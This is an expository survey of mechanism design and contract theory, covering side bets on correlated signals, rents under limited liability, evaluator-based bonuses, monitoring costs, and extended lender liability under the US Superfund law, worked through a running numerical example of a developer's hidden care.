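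A cheap developer that makes this claim gains 5 in pay and expects to lose 0.2*B*, so *B* must be at least 25. A costly developer would expect to win 0.2*B*, but it would lose 15 by accepting a payment of 15 for work that costs it 30, so *B* must be at most 75. Any stake between 25 and 75 works. If the middle cost were 25 instead of 15, the same reasoning would require *B* to be at least 75 and at most 25, and no stake would work. With costs *c*₁ < *c*₂ < *c*₃ and probabilities *p*₁ < *p*₂ < *p*₃ of a "costly" reading, the requirement is

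(*c*₂ − *c*₁)/(*c*₃ − *c*₂) ≤ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)/(*p*₃ − *p*₂).

A more detailed estimate would remove the difficulty. Suppose it could also read "middling", and did so 50% of the time for the middle developer and 30% of the time for the other two. A developer claiming 25 could then be required to take a bet that wins 37.5 if the estimate reads "middling" and loses 37.5 if it doesn't. The bet would be fair to the middle developer, but either of the others would lose 15 on average, which is what a cheap developer would gain by claiming 25.

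McAfee and Reny (1992), in *Correlated Information and Mechanism Design*, extended the theory to a continuous range of types, where the developer's cost, say, could be any number in an interval. Label the types *t* from 0 to 1, and let *f*(*s* | *t*) be the probability density of signal *s* for type *t*. Their condition is that, for every type *t*₀,

*f*(· | *t*₀) ≠ ∫ *f*(· | *t*) μ(d*t*)

for every way μ of spreading weight over the types, except the one that puts all the weight on *t*₀. This is the rule against averages again. If it holds, the principal can offer a finite menu of fees that depend on the signal and leave every type a rent as small as the principal likes, though not always exactly zero. If it fails, some rents are out of the principal's reach.

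McAfee and Reny also show that correlation by itself is not quite enough to remove the rent. With the density *f*(*s* | *t*) = 1 + (2*s* − 1)*t*, higher types tend to produce higher signals. But the signal distribution for type ½ is the average of those for types 0 and 1, and the expected cost of any bet is linear in type. A bet that is fair to type ½ and has a positive expected cost for type 1 must therefore pay type 0 the same amount on average.

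### What the side bet assumes

The bet works only if the developer can cover its losses. In the example, care costs at most 30, but an honest developer must be able to lose 60, or 510 if the odds are 51% and 49%. Danau and Vinella call such high punishments a serious drawback, and later work on capped penalties examines how much of the rent returns. Holmström's lecture describes a similar example for hidden effort, which he calls "extremely unrealistic". James Mirrlees showed that, if output follows a normal distribution and there is no limit to how badly off the agent can be, the principal can get as close to the first best as it likes by making punishments ever rarer and harsher.

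The developer must also be risk-neutral. Under the rule of thumb used above for extra pay, a developer would want about 6 to accept the bet of 40 against 60. The principal would still gain, since it would pay 6 to each costly developer and save a rent of 20 on each cheap one. For the bet of 490 against 510, the extra pay would be about 660, so the principal would do better to pay the rent.

Both sides must know the correlation precisely. If the principal designs the bet for probabilities of 60% and 40%, but the true ones are 55% and 45%, an honest costly developer would expect to lose 5 and would refuse the contract, while a cheap one could still gain 5 by lying. With stakes of 490 and 510, an error of just one percentage point in each probability does more damage. If the true probability were 50% for both types, the honest developer would expect to lose 10 and the liar would expect to gain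 10.

Finally, the result requires that nobody can alter the signal. A developer that has accepted the bet gains 100 if the estimate is "costly" rather than "cheap", and 1,000 when the odds are 51% and 49%. The weaker the correlation, the more the developer gains by influencing the estimate, a problem covered in the literature on gaming.

### How economists received the result

In many standard models, private information earns a rent, and the principal distorts the contract to reduce it. These models assume that each party's information is statistically independent of everyone else's. McAfee and Reny used their theorem to argue that the rents and distortions are an artifact of that assumption. They believed that correlated information is natural in many economic problems, and concluded that private information is often worthless to those who hold it. They applied the argument to bargaining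 between a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation, and found conditions under which correlation allows every worthwhile trade to happen.

Other economists looked for what the extraction models had left out. In *Extraction of the Surplus in Standard Auctions*, Amarante (2003) summarises the claim as covering "nearly all auctions" and credits Robert with showing that it fails if bidders have limited liability or dislike risk. Amarante adds that it fails if bidders' payments can depend only on the bids, as they do in the most popular auctions. The entry fees in the example above depend on more than the bids, because each bidder chooses a fee schedule separately from its bid.

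Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, questioned whether full extraction is generically possible. Crémer and McLean had considered models with a fixed number of types. This family of models is not convex, because a mixture of two models in it can fall outside it, and Heifetz and Neeman show that Crémer and McLean's result depends on this lack of convexity. In a family that includes such mixtures, full extraction depends on whether a person's beliefs about others reveal that person's own preferences.

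The outside estimate example shows why. The side bet assumes that every developer that expects a "costly" reading 60% of the time has a cost of 30. Suppose some low-cost developers have unusual accounts and also expect a "costly" reading 60% of the time. The bet is fair for them too, so they can claim a cost of 30 and keep the full 20. Larger stakes would not help, because both groups expect the same odds of every reading, so any bet that is fair to the high-cost developers is also fair to these low-cost ones.

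## 1990 to 2018: what a signal is worth when penalties are capped

The side bet on an outside estimate removes the whole rent only if an honest high-cost developer can afford to lose 60. Almost any correlation is enough to remove the rent if losses are not capped. From 1990 onwards, economists worked out that when losses are capped, the rent the developer keeps depends on the strength of the signal.

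### A side bet with a limited loss

In that example, care costs 10 or 30 with equal probability, and the estimate is "costly" for 60% of high-cost developers and 40% of low-cost ones. Without the estimate, low-cost developers keep a rent of 20.

Suppose the developer can lose at most 30 on the bet. For an honest high-cost developer to break even, the bet must then pay it 20 when the estimate reads "costly", since 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 30 = 0. A low-cost developer that lies expects to lose 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 20 = 10 on the bet. Lying still leaves it 10 better off, so the principal must leave it a rent of 10. The principal gains 75 on average, compared with 70 without the estimate and 80 with an unlimited bet.

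In general, let *L* be the largest loss the developer can bear, Δ the difference in cost, and *p* and *q* the probabilities of a "costly" reading for high-cost and low-cost developers. The rent is

Δ − *L*(1 − *q*/*p*),

or zero if this is negative. The table applies the formula to the difference in cost of 20.

| "Costly" reading for high-cost and low-cost developers | Rent left if the loss is at most 30 |
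|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 0 |
| 75% and 25% | 0 |
| 60% and 40% | 10 |
| 55% and 45% | 14.5 |
| 51% and 49% | 18.8 |
| 50.1% and 49.9% | 19.9 |

Gary-Bobo and Spiegel (2006), in *Optimal state-contingent regulation under limited liability*, model a regulated firm that privately knows how efficient it is. The signal is a public cost shock, such as a series of equipment failures, which is more likely at an inefficient firm. They show that the regulator can reach the first best only if the largest loss the firm can bear and the correlation between the shock and inefficiency are together large enough. Otherwise the regulator leaves the efficient firm a rent and orders less from the inefficient one. The cap on losses may reflect the firm's wealth, or the regulator may set it because a firm in financial distress could interrupt service and embarrass the regulator.

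*Contractual Design with Correlated Information under Limited Liability* (Demougin and Garvie, 1991), the earliest analysis of this kind, compares two caps. Under the first, the principal's payment to the agent can never be negative. In the example, a high-cost developer can then lose at most the 30 it is due for its work, so an estimate with odds of 75% and 25% or better removes the whole rent. Under the second, the agent's profit can never be negative. An honest developer could then only win a bet, so no bet can be fair, and the cap matters however informative the signal is.

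Demougin and Garvie still found that welfare rises with signal quality under this stricter cap. Suppose three suppliers have unit costs of 1, 2 and 3, and the buyer orders 80 units from the middle supplier and 50 from the high-cost one. To stop the middle supplier from claiming a cost of 3, the buyer must leave it a profit of 50. If the buyer pays this as a flat sum, the low-cost supplier could claim a cost of 2 and make 80 + 50 = 130.

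Suppose an estimate comes out "costly" 40% of the time for the low-cost supplier and 50% for the middle one. The buyer can pay the middle supplier 100 after a "costly" estimate and nothing extra otherwise. The middle supplier still expects 50, but a low-cost supplier posing as the middle one would expect only 40, so the low-cost supplier's rent falls to 120. No supplier ever makes a loss. Gary-Bobo and Spiegel's regulator uses the same method when the first best cannot be achieved. It holds the firm at its largest permitted loss in every state except the one most typical of high-cost firms, and pays any rent in that state.

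### Developers with middling costs

When the signal can take several values, Gary-Bobo and Spiegel show that the bet with the smallest loss rewards the firm for one value and charges it the same amount for each of the others. The firm does not know in advance which value will occur, so only the expected punishment affects what it reports. Spreading that punishment over many values keeps each loss small.

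Danau and Vinella found that this advice can fail when developers on both sides of the range are tempted to pose as one in the middle. Suppose care costs 10, 25 or 28, and the estimate has three readings with the following odds.

| Cost of care | "Cheap" | "Middling" | "Costly" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 25 | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| 28 | 20% | 30% | 50% |

A developer that claims a cost of 25 must accept a bet that breaks even on average if the claim is true. A developer whose cost is 10 must lose at least 15 on average from the bet, since it would gain 15 by lying. The bet must also be worth no more than 3 to a developer whose cost is 28, which would lose 3 by accepting a payment of 25.

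Rewarding the "costly" reading cannot meet both conditions. Deterring the developer with a cost of 10 requires a loss of 45 on the other readings, and that bet would be worth 30 to the developer with a cost of 28. Rewarding "middling" works, with a gain of 90 on that reading and a loss of 60 on the others. But a bet with three different amounts reduces the largest loss to 54, which the developer loses on "cheap", while gaining 36 on "middling" and 6 on "costly".

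A developer that can lose at most 55 would therefore keep a rent under a bet with two amounts but not under the bet with three. If the developer can lose less than the cut-off, 54 here, the principal has to give up something. In the cases that Danau and Vinella solve, the principal generally does best to leave a rent to only one of the two extreme types, and which one depends partly on how common each type is.

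All these bets require a signal that a court can verify. Gonzalez-Morin and Martimort (2026), in *On The (Relative) Merits of Money Burning For Optimal Contracting*, consider a signal that only the principal sees. In the example with two types and no cap, the principal pays a high-cost developer 70 after a "costly" signal and collects 30 from it after a "cheap" one. If nobody else could see the signal, the principal would always report "cheap".

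The buyer could make its reports credible by committing to spend 70 in either case and destroying the 100 that the developer does not receive. Economists call this money burning, and the costs of a dispute are one real-world form of it. In the example, it would cost an extra 40 for each high-cost developer and save 20 for each low-cost one. Gonzalez-Morin and Martimort find that burning money can remove the whole rent but is never the best way to use the signal if the buyer can vary the size of its order instead.

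### The rent when care is hidden

In the running example, the principal cannot observe care. The earlier formula for the rent when the principal rewards a harm-free period also holds when the principal rewards any other event. Suppose the principal pays a bonus *B* after some event and otherwise takes the developer's liable wealth *W*, so the developer ends up with *B* − *W* after the event. Let the event have probability *a* with care and *b* without it, so its evidence ratio is *r* = *a*/*b*.

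1. Care pays the developer only if (*a* − *b*)*B* is at least 10. The cheapest bonus is therefore 10/(*a* − *b*).
2. At that bonus, a careful developer expects *aB* − 10 − *W*, which equals *bB* − *W*, the amount a careless developer would expect.
3. Substituting for *B* gives a rent of 10*b*/(*a* − *b*) − *W*, which is the same as 10/(*r* − 1) − *W*.

If the result is negative, the principal takes less than *W* and the rent is zero. For any cost of care *c*,

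rent = max{0, *c*/(*r* − 1) − *W*}.

The formula also implies that the principal should pay one bonus, on the event with the highest evidence ratio, *r*. For every dollar that a careful developer expects from the bonus, a careless one expects 1/*r* dollars. The principal can therefore make neglect less profitable by moving the bonus to an event with a higher ratio and adjusting its size to keep the careful developer's expected pay the same. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2014), in *The Informativeness Principle Under Limited Liability*, prove that payment goes only to events with the highest ratio when the agent chooses between two levels of effort.

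The next table shows what this means for a developer with no liable wealth.

| Rewarded event | Evidence ratio | Bonus | Expected payment | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | 1.06 | 200 | 190 | 180 |
| Pass | 3.00 | 16.7 | 15 | 5 |
| Pass, no harm | 3.17 | 17.1 | 14.6 | 4.6 |

The evaluator makes it worthwhile for the principal to buy care from a developer that has nothing to lose, because care saves the principal 20 and now costs 14.6 instead of 190. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the evaluator's verdict, and adding the harm record saves less than 0.4. Liable wealth of 4.6, instead of 180, is now enough to remove the rent.

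A careful developer still misses the bonus 14.5% of the time, including the 4.5% of cases in which it passes the evaluation and then has an accident. That outcome is evidence of care, because it is 1.5 times as likely with care as with neglect. The developer still gets nothing for it, because a dollar paid there discourages neglect less than a dollar paid after a pass without harm.

The evaluator matters even more for the rare catastrophe described earlier. If a developer without wealth is rewarded only when it passes the evaluation and no harm occurs, rather than whenever no harm occurs, its rent falls from 9,980 to just under 5.

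But a barely informative evaluator helps little. In the main example, the principal buys care from a developer with no wealth only if the rent is at most 10, which requires a ratio of at least 2. An evaluator that passes 90% of careful developers must therefore pass at most 47.5% of careless ones.

### When the bonus is also capped

The best event to reward may be so unlikely that the principal cannot afford the bonus. Innes (1990), in *Limited liability and incentive contracting with ex-ante action choices*, studied contracts in which neither side can pay more than it has. As Chaigneau and colleagues describe the result, the agent receives nothing if output is below a threshold and all of the output if it is above.

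Innes also considered a constraint that neither side's share may fall when output rises. Otherwise the agent could borrow money to inflate its results, or the principal could destroy output to avoid paying. Under this constraint, the agent keeps whatever is left above a fixed amount, as a borrower does after repaying a debt. *The form of incentive contracts* (2012) gives a condition that determines whether the best contract is debt or a capped bonus.

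In the running example, suppose the principal can pay at most 16.8 after any event. A bonus of 16.8 for a pass without harm is slightly too small to motivate care, so the principal must also pay 11.5 after a pass followed by harm, the event with the next highest ratio. If the principal can pay at most 16.6, no contract induces care from a developer without wealth, because even if every pass were rewarded, care would raise the developer's expected pay by less than the 10 it costs.

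The same identity for the rent appears in *Midterm Review*, a working paper by Cetemen, Kim and colleagues (2026). In its model, the agent's output depends on effort and normally distributed luck, and the principal can pay anything from zero up to a cap. The best single contract pays the full cap if output exceeds a threshold, and the agent's rent is what it could earn by shirking.

Raising the cap lets the principal set a higher bar for the prize. If luck is normally distributed and effort raises output by one standard deviation, a prize of about 7 times the cost of effort leaves the agent a rent of about 17% of that cost. A prize of about 47 times the cost leaves about 6%, and the rent goes to zero as the cap rises further, because very high output can be arbitrarily strong evidence of effort. In the running example the evidence ratio never exceeds 3.17, so the principal gains nothing from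 raising the cap above 17.1.

Cetemen and colleagues also show that a principal with a tight budget can use one rent to motivate care in two periods. Suppose the developer works for two periods and the principal renews the contract only after a pass without harm. The second contract is worth 4.6 to the developer, so the first bonus can fall from 17.1 to 12.5, which cuts the developer's total rent from 9.2 to 4.6. The principal goes without the developer's care in the second period 14.5% of the time, but is still about 3.2 better off than if it always renewed.

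A single bonus of 30.4 for a pass without harm in both periods would do better still, leaving a total rent of only 2.2, as long as the developer did not learn the first result before choosing its care in the second period. Cetemen and colleagues similarly conclude that an interim review is valuable when the cap on payments is tight, but that with a high enough cap the principal should wait and settle everything at the end.

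### Informative signals with no value

Chaigneau and colleagues show that Holmström's informativeness principle does not hold when the agent has limited liability, contrary to a conjecture in Jean Tirole's 2006 textbook. A signal helps only if it changes the evidence ratio of the events that the principal would reward, because after other events the developer already receives the minimum and unfavourable evidence cannot reduce its pay.

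In their first example, output is high two-thirds of the time with effort and a quarter of the time without it, a ratio of 8/3. A second signal gives no further information about effort when output is high. When output is low, the ratio is either 1/3 or 2/3, depending on the signal. The best contract does not use this signal and pays 2.4 times the cost of effort whenever output is high. The agent keeps a rent of 0.6 times the cost of effort, which matches the formula, 1/(8/3 − 1) = 0.6. The outcome is the same in another of their examples, where the agent is risk-averse, so the cause is limited liability and not indifference to risk.

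Suppose there is no evaluator, but an investigator examines every harm and either clears the developer or does not. Harm has an evidence ratio of 0.5, so if care makes clearance *x* times as likely, harm followed by clearance has a ratio of 0.5*x*. The principal already rewards harm-free periods, which have a ratio of 1.06, so the investigator's finding improves the contract only if 0.5*x* exceeds 1.06, which means *x* must be greater than about 2.1. The threshold is the same with the evaluator, because a pass triples both ratios.

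If the investigator clears 80% of careful developers and 40% of careless ones, the finding is informative but does not improve the contract. If it clears 90% and 30%, harm followed by clearance is 1.5 times as likely when the developer is careful, and rewarding only that event would cut the rent from 180 to 20. But the principal would then pay 667 for an accident with a favourable report and nothing for avoiding accidents, which could give the developer a reason to cause one. A more sensible contract pays the same bonus of 154 whether the developer avoids harm or is cleared after it, which leaves a rent of 143.

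When the principal's payments are also capped by output, Chaigneau and colleagues find that a signal matters only if it is informative at the threshold where the agent starts to be paid. After a catastrophe the firm dismisses the manager without pay in any case, so an inquiry into whether bad luck or neglect was the cause does not improve incentives. The inquiry may still be worthwhile if it helps find and fix the fault.

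An evaluator's quality therefore depends on how many times more likely a careful developer is to pass than a careless one. Suppose one evaluator passes 99.9% of careful developers and half of careless ones. A fail would be almost conclusive proof of neglect, but the rent would be 9, because a pass is only twice as likely with care. A much stricter evaluator might pass 50% of careful developers and 10% of careless ones, which would reduce the rent to 2.3. However, the bonus would have to rise to 26, and a risk-averse developer would want extra pay because the reward is so uncertain.

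### Monitoring against incentives

Better evidence usually costs money, so the principal has to choose between spending on monitoring and conceding rent. In the running example, suppose each evaluator charges 2, their errors are independent, and the principal pays the bonus only if every evaluator passes the product and no harm occurs. The developer has no liable wealth.

| Evaluators | Evidence ratio | Bonus | Rent | Rent plus fees |
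|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.06 | 200 | 180 | 180 |
| 1 | 3.17 | 17.1 | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| 2 | 9.5 | 14.5 | 1.2 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 28.5 | 15.0 | 0.4 | 6.4 |

Two evaluators are best at a fee of 2 each. If each charged 4, the principal would hire only one and offer a larger bonus. The principal would do the same at the original fee if the developer could lose 4, because the rent with one evaluator would already be down to 0.6. *Monitoring versus incentives* (Demougin and Fluet, 2001) shows in general that the principal uses less monitoring and stronger incentives when monitoring becomes more expensive or the agent can lose more.

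They also find that the cheapest way to get more effort is sometimes to weaken the financial incentive and monitor much more precisely. Suppose each evaluator charges 3.5 and the odds are the same as before. When care costs 10, the principal does best with one evaluator and a bonus of 17.1. If the principal raises its standard of care so that care costs 11, it is cheaper to hire a second evaluator and cut the bonus to 16.

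Demougin and Fluet (1995), in *Monitoring, Moral Hazard and Limited Liability*, had already shown that when the principal chooses how much to monitor, the limit on the agent's liability always binds. A developer that can lose 5 has slightly more than the 4.6 needed to eliminate its rent with one evaluator. The principal could switch to a slightly less accurate evaluator that passes up to 31.7% of careless developers and still leave no rent. If accuracy is costly, the principal will reduce it until the liability limit binds again. A wealthier developer therefore saves the principal money even when the developer already earns no rent, because the principal can spend less on checking it.

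### Private costs and hidden care together

Many developers have both kinds of advantage, because the principal cannot see their care and does not know their costs. Suppose the developer also supplies the principal with a product that costs either 50 or 56 to make, with equal probability, and only the developer knows which. The developer has no liable wealth, and there is one evaluator.

If the principal wanted only the product, it would pay 56 and a low-cost developer would keep 6 as rent. The principal can get that developer to take care without raising its rent by paying a base of 51.4 plus the bonus of 17.1 for a pass without harm. Then 4.6 of the 6 that the principal already owes depends on the outcome.

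Care is more expensive to obtain from a high-cost developer, which would otherwise earn nothing and now needs a rent of 4.6. A low-cost developer could claim the same terms, so its rent rises from 6 to 10.6. The additional care is worth 10 after its cost, but only the high-cost half of developers supply it, while every developer's rent rises by 4.6. The principal gains about 0.4 on average. If more than about 54% of developers had low costs, the principal would do better not to ask high-cost developers for care.

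Martimort, Poudou and Thomas (2025), in *Optimal Contracts under Moral Hazard, Adverse Selection and Limited Liability*, analyse this problem for a seller whose unit cost can take any value in a range and whose effort may reduce a fixed cost. Because the seller has no assets, its total rent must be at least the rent that hidden effort alone would require. The most efficient sellers earn more than this from their private information, so they can in effect post the excess as a bond and may make the first-best effort.

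Less efficient sellers have little to put at stake, so the buyer offers them smaller bonuses and accepts less effort. The buyer also reduces their orders by less than it would if effort were observable, because a larger order brings a larger payment that the buyer can make conditional on results. Even the seller with the highest cost keeps a positive rent, since the buyer could remove it only by giving up all of that seller's effort.

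The buyer may also do best by offering the same terms to several of the least efficient types of seller. *On the Optimality of One Size Fits all Contracts* (2012) models an extreme case in which workers have limited liability and their ability and effort are both hidden. The best menu there is a single bonus contract.

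## 1995 to 2006: when investors or customers of the developer are made liable too

When a developer has too few assets to pay for the harm it causes, lawmakers can make those who do business with it liable, which economists call extended liability. The best-known example is the US law on cleaning up contaminated sites, the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act of 1980 (CERCLA, or Superfund). As Hiriart and Martimort describe it, the law covers current and former owners and operators of a site, anyone who arranged for waste to go there, and the firms that transported it. If the polluter is judgment-proof, the others may have to pay.

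### Banks under Superfund

The hardest cases concerned banks. The law exempts a lender that holds a claim on a site only to secure its loan and takes no part in managing it. Boyer and Laffont (1995), in *Environmental Protection, Producer Insolvency and Lender Liability*, describe how American courts tried to apply that exemption. In the Mirabile case of 1985, the court treated Mellon Bank as an operator because it had supervised the borrower more closely than two other lenders, which were not held liable. In 1986 a court held a Maryland bank liable as an owner because it had foreclosed on the polluted property. In the Fleet Factors case of 1990–91, a lender's role in its borrower's finances was enough for liability because it gave the lender an "ability to influence" the rest of the business.

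The Fleet Factors court argued that liability would push lenders to check how their borrowers handled waste. But a lender that checked regularly also risked being treated as an operator, so the rule partly discouraged the supervision it was meant to encourage. In the 1990 Bergsoe case, another court read the exemption for lenders more generously. On 30 September 1996, President Clinton signed what Buzbee (1996) calls the first significant amendments to the law in a decade. According to WilmerHale's *Limits on Lender and Fiduciary Liability* (1996), a lender that complies with the amendments can avoid clean-up liability.

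### How lender liability can reduce care

Pitchford (1995), in *How Liable Should a Lender Be?*, showed that making a lender liable can cause more accidents. The lender in his model is competitive, so it has to break even. If it must pay victims after an accident, it can't recover the money from a bankrupt borrower, so it charges more when no accident happens. The borrower then gains less from avoiding an accident and takes less care.

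In the running example, suppose a developer has assets of $205 million after the ordinary repayments on its loan. If harm occurs, it loses all of this, which is more than the $200 million it needs to have at stake, so it takes care.

Now suppose the lender must pay the remaining 195 of the 400 in damages. If the lender expects the developer to take care, it must charge about 10 extra in each harm-free period to break even. That leaves the developer with only 195 at stake, so it stops taking care. The lender foresees this and raises its charge to about 22. The victims now receive full compensation, but the probability of harm has doubled.

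Pitchford concluded that partial lender liability works best. In the example, a lender that owes only 95 charges an extra 5, which leaves the developer with exactly 200 at stake. The developer still takes care, and victims get 300 instead of 205. The small charge doesn't reduce care here because care is all or nothing. In Pitchford's model, care varies continuously, and every dollar of liability beyond the owner's wealth reduces it. He also found that requiring owners to put in a minimum amount of their own money can be as efficient as partial lender liability, though the lender may contribute less to the victims.

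Boyer and Laffont objected that Pitchford takes the owner's wealth as given and that, under his rule, poor owners would end up running the hazardous industries. They argued that if a lender can insist on how much money an owner puts in, it could also look for an owner rich enough to cover the harm, and the conflict between compensating victims and preventing accidents would disappear. Their own model also favours partial liability, but its reason is that full liability makes a lender lend too little when it cannot see its borrower's profits.

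Other economists questioned the assumption that lenders are competitive. Balkenborg (2001) gave the lender market power, and Hiriart and Martimort report that extending liability then regains some of its value. In the running example, a lender with all the bargaining power and no liability would take as much of the developer's profit as it could, without regard to care. If the lender owes the 400, care saves it 20, so it faces the same decision as the principal and will pay for care when the developer's liable wealth is 170 or more.

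Lewis and Sappington (2001), in a comment on Pitchford's paper, reached a similar conclusion by allowing for more outcomes than accident or no accident. One plausible reason is that a small accident leaves the developer with some money, so the lender can recover part of its costs, which gives the developer more reason to be careful. In his reply, Pitchford (2001) accepted that a creditor's wealth and bargaining power weaken the perverse effect.

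The 1996 amendments made it possible to test the question on real firms. Bellon (2026), in *Fresh Start or Fresh Water*, used US environmental and census data to compare firms whose lenders gained more or less protection from the change. Where lenders' exposure fell, firms polluted more and cut their investment in pollution control by 14.7%, with only small effects on production and employment. In an earlier draft, Bellon discussed Pitchford's model, in which less lender liability makes borrowing cheaper. Lenders with more exposure charged more, as Pitchford expected, but more exposure went with less pollution. That counts against the perverse effect, at least for lenders whose collateral is the contaminated property. Such lenders can probably observe some of the borrower's behavior, whereas Pitchford's model assumes they observe none of it.

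In *From Pigou to Extended Liability*, Tirole (2009) observes that Pitchford's government cannot collect money from a firm unless there is an accident, so the lender collects it instead. If the government could charge all firms for a clean-up fund, it would not need the lender to collect the money, and extending liability would help only if the lender knew something about the firm that the government did not.

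### The rent when care can take any value

Hiriart and Martimort likewise give the regulator more tools. It can fine the developer after an accident and reward it otherwise, and it counts any profit left in private hands as costly. Their developer has no money and works for a private partner, which could be a parent company, a lender or a customer, and which values the work at Π.

Care, written *e*, is now the probability that no harm occurs, and it can take any value between 0 and 1. It costs the developer ψ(*e*), and each extra unit costs more than the last. Let *G* be the difference between what the developer receives, from everyone, after no harm and after harm. The developer chooses *e* to maximise *eG* − ψ(*e*), so it raises care until

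*G* = ψ′(*e*),

where ψ′ is the cost of a little more care. As before, the cheapest contract for a developer with no money pays *G* after no harm and leaves it with nothing after harm. Its rent is

*R*(*e*) = *e*ψ′(*e*) − ψ(*e*).

This corresponds to the rent of 180 in the running example, except that the regulator can now reduce it by accepting a little less care.

How far it goes depends on λ, the extra cost to society of raising a dollar of public money. In the first best, care satisfies *D* = ψ′(*e*), where *D* is the harm. When care is hidden, raising it slightly also raises the rent by *e*ψ″(*e*), where ψ″ is the rate at which ψ′ rises. The regulator values output and safety at 1 + λ and loses λ on each dollar of rent, so second-best care satisfies

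*D* = ψ′(*e*) + [λ/(1+λ)]·*e*ψ″(*e*).

This example uses ψ(*e*) = 500*e*², *D* = 800 and λ = 0.3, which Hiriart and Martimort call a commonly accepted value. First-best care solves 800 = 1000*e*, so *e* = 0.80. Second-best care solves 800 = 1000*e* + 0.231 × 1000*e*, so *e* = 0.65. The developer receives 650 if no harm occurs and nothing if it does, and its rent is 500 × 0.65², or about 211.

This quadratic cost is simpler than the general case in Hiriart and Martimort. They assume that ψ′ rises at an increasing rate and becomes infinite as *e* approaches 1, so that care never reaches certainty. Here ψ′ rises at a constant rate and reaches only 1,000 at *e* = 1. This simplification causes no problem because the best level of care is below 1.

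### Why the partner undoes the regulator's incentive

Suppose the partnership is worth Π = 400. If the regulator could control the private contract, it would order the partner to pay the developer 400 whether or not harm occurs, then fine the developer 400 after harm and reward it with 250 otherwise. The developer would end up with nothing after harm and 650 otherwise, as intended. The partner would earn nothing and have no influence on care, so its wealth would be irrelevant.

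Regulators usually cannot do this, because they often do not know who a firm's partners are, let alone what their contracts contain. Suppose, then, that the regulator offers the same fine and reward but the partner writes its own contract and has all the bargaining power. The partner does not suffer from the harm. It sees only that a careful developer costs it money, since more care means more rent. Let *Z* be the gap between the regulator's payments after no harm and after harm, here 650. The partner raises care only until

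*Z* = ψ′(*e*) + *e*ψ″(*e*).

The developer responds to ψ′(*e*) alone, so the partner must cancel the rest of *Z*. It does this by paying the developer *e*ψ″(*e*) less when there is no harm than when there is harm. In the example, the equation becomes 650 = 2000*e*, and care falls from 0.65 to 0.325. The partner pays 400 after harm, which covers the fine, and 75 if there is no harm. The partner now earns about 106 on average.

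Hiriart and Martimort consider whether a court could treat a contract that pays more after an accident as a crime, since it appears to encourage accidents. They doubt that the court could prove the case, because the same payments would look like an ordinary reward for performance if the partner's business happened to be more profitable in the circumstances in which accidents occur.

The problem depends on who has the bargaining power. A dominant developer would take the whole 400 from its partner in either case, so the regulator's incentive would stay intact. The regulator then gets second-best care at no extra cost, as long as the fine is no more than the 400 the developer can pay out of the deal.

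### How much the partner must be able to lose

Against a dominant partner, the regulator can restore care to 0.65 by setting a fine after harm and a reward otherwise that add up to 2000 × 0.65 = 1,300, well above the harm of 800. It fines the developer 822.5 after harm and rewards it with 477.5 otherwise. The partner pays the developer 822.5 after harm, which keeps it solvent, and 172.5 otherwise. The partner loses 422.5 after harm and gains 227.5 otherwise, so it breaks even on average.

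So the scheme works only if the partner can lose 422.5 beyond the 400 it gets from the deal. If the most it can lose beyond the 400 is *w*, its expected profit is at least *e*²ψ″(*e*) − *w*, which here is 1000*e*² − *w*. When *w* is below 422.5, the regulator has to accept less care than *e* = 0.65, leave the partner a profit, or both.

At first the regulator prefers to reduce care by just enough to keep the partner's profit at zero. But each further reduction sacrifices more safety, so below a certain level of wealth the regulator does better to hold care steady and let the partner keep a rent as well. The total rent is then 500*e*² for the developer plus 1000*e*² − *w* for the partner, and care solves 800 = 1000*e* + 0.231 × 3000*e*, so *e* is about 0.47.

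| Partner's seizable wealth beyond the deal | Care | Developer's rent | Partner's rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 112 | 223 |
| 100 | 0.47 | 112 | 123 |
| 223 | 0.47 | 112 | 0 |
| 300 | 0.55 | 150 | 0 |
| 422 or more | 0.65 | 211 | 0 |

Until the partner's wealth reaches 223, more wealth reduces its rent and leaves care unchanged. Between 223 and 422, more wealth increases care, and above 422 it has no further effect. By the regulator's measure, a partner that can lose 422 is worth about 92 more to society than one that can lose nothing.

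Hiriart and Martimort state the result for any balance of power. Let β be the weight that the private contract gives to the developer's gains relative to the partner's, so that β = 0 when the partner dictates terms and β = 1 when the two are equals. Care with a poor partner then solves

*D* = ψ′(*e*) + [λ/(1+λ)]·[(3 − β)*e*ψ″(*e*) + (1 − β)*e*²ψ‴(*e*)],

and the two wealth thresholds are (1 − β)*e*²ψ″(*e*), evaluated at this level of care and at second-best care. With quadratic cost the term in ψ‴ is zero. At β = ½ the upper threshold falls to 211, and at β = 1 it vanishes.

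Several powerful partners make the problem worse, because each reduces the developer's rent without regard to the others and the reductions add up. Two dominant partners would need a combined 845 to restore care of 0.65, twice what one would need.

Customers also respond to liability by changing how much they buy. *Environmental Risk Regulation and Liability under Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard* (Hiriart and Martimort, 2004) studies a buyer that does not know its supplier's production cost. Making a wealthy buyer pay for the full damage can sometimes achieve the same result as the best regulation. A buyer with little money would lose its gains from the trade if an accident happened, so it has its own reason to want care, but it also cuts its orders much more than the best regulation would.

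### When the regulator can fine but not reward

US environmental agencies often cannot pay firms for a good record, so Hiriart and Martimort solve the problem again with fines only. Pitchford's effect then reappears.

With Π still at 400 and the developer holding the bargaining power, a fine of 400 produces care of 0.40. If the fine is 443, the partner must contribute 43. It recovers this by paying the developer only 300 after a good record, and care falls to 0.30. If the fine is above about 451, the partner cannot break even on any terms and refuses to deal.

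With a dominant partner, care starts lower, at 0.20 for a fine of 400, but increasing the fine to 443 raises it to 0.22. The partner was already paying less for a good record to hold down the developer's rent, and a larger fine gives it more reason to prevent accidents. The same extra liability can therefore raise or lower care depending on who dictates the private contract, and a regulator may find it hard to observe who does.

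### Whom to fine

So far, only the total fine has mattered, not how the regulator divides it between the developer and its partner. Hiriart and Martimort credit this equivalence principle to Newman and Wright (1990) and to Segerson and Tietenberg (1992). If the regulator moves 50 of a fine from the partner to the developer, the partner can raise its payment to the developer after harm by 50, which leaves both with the same payoffs as before.

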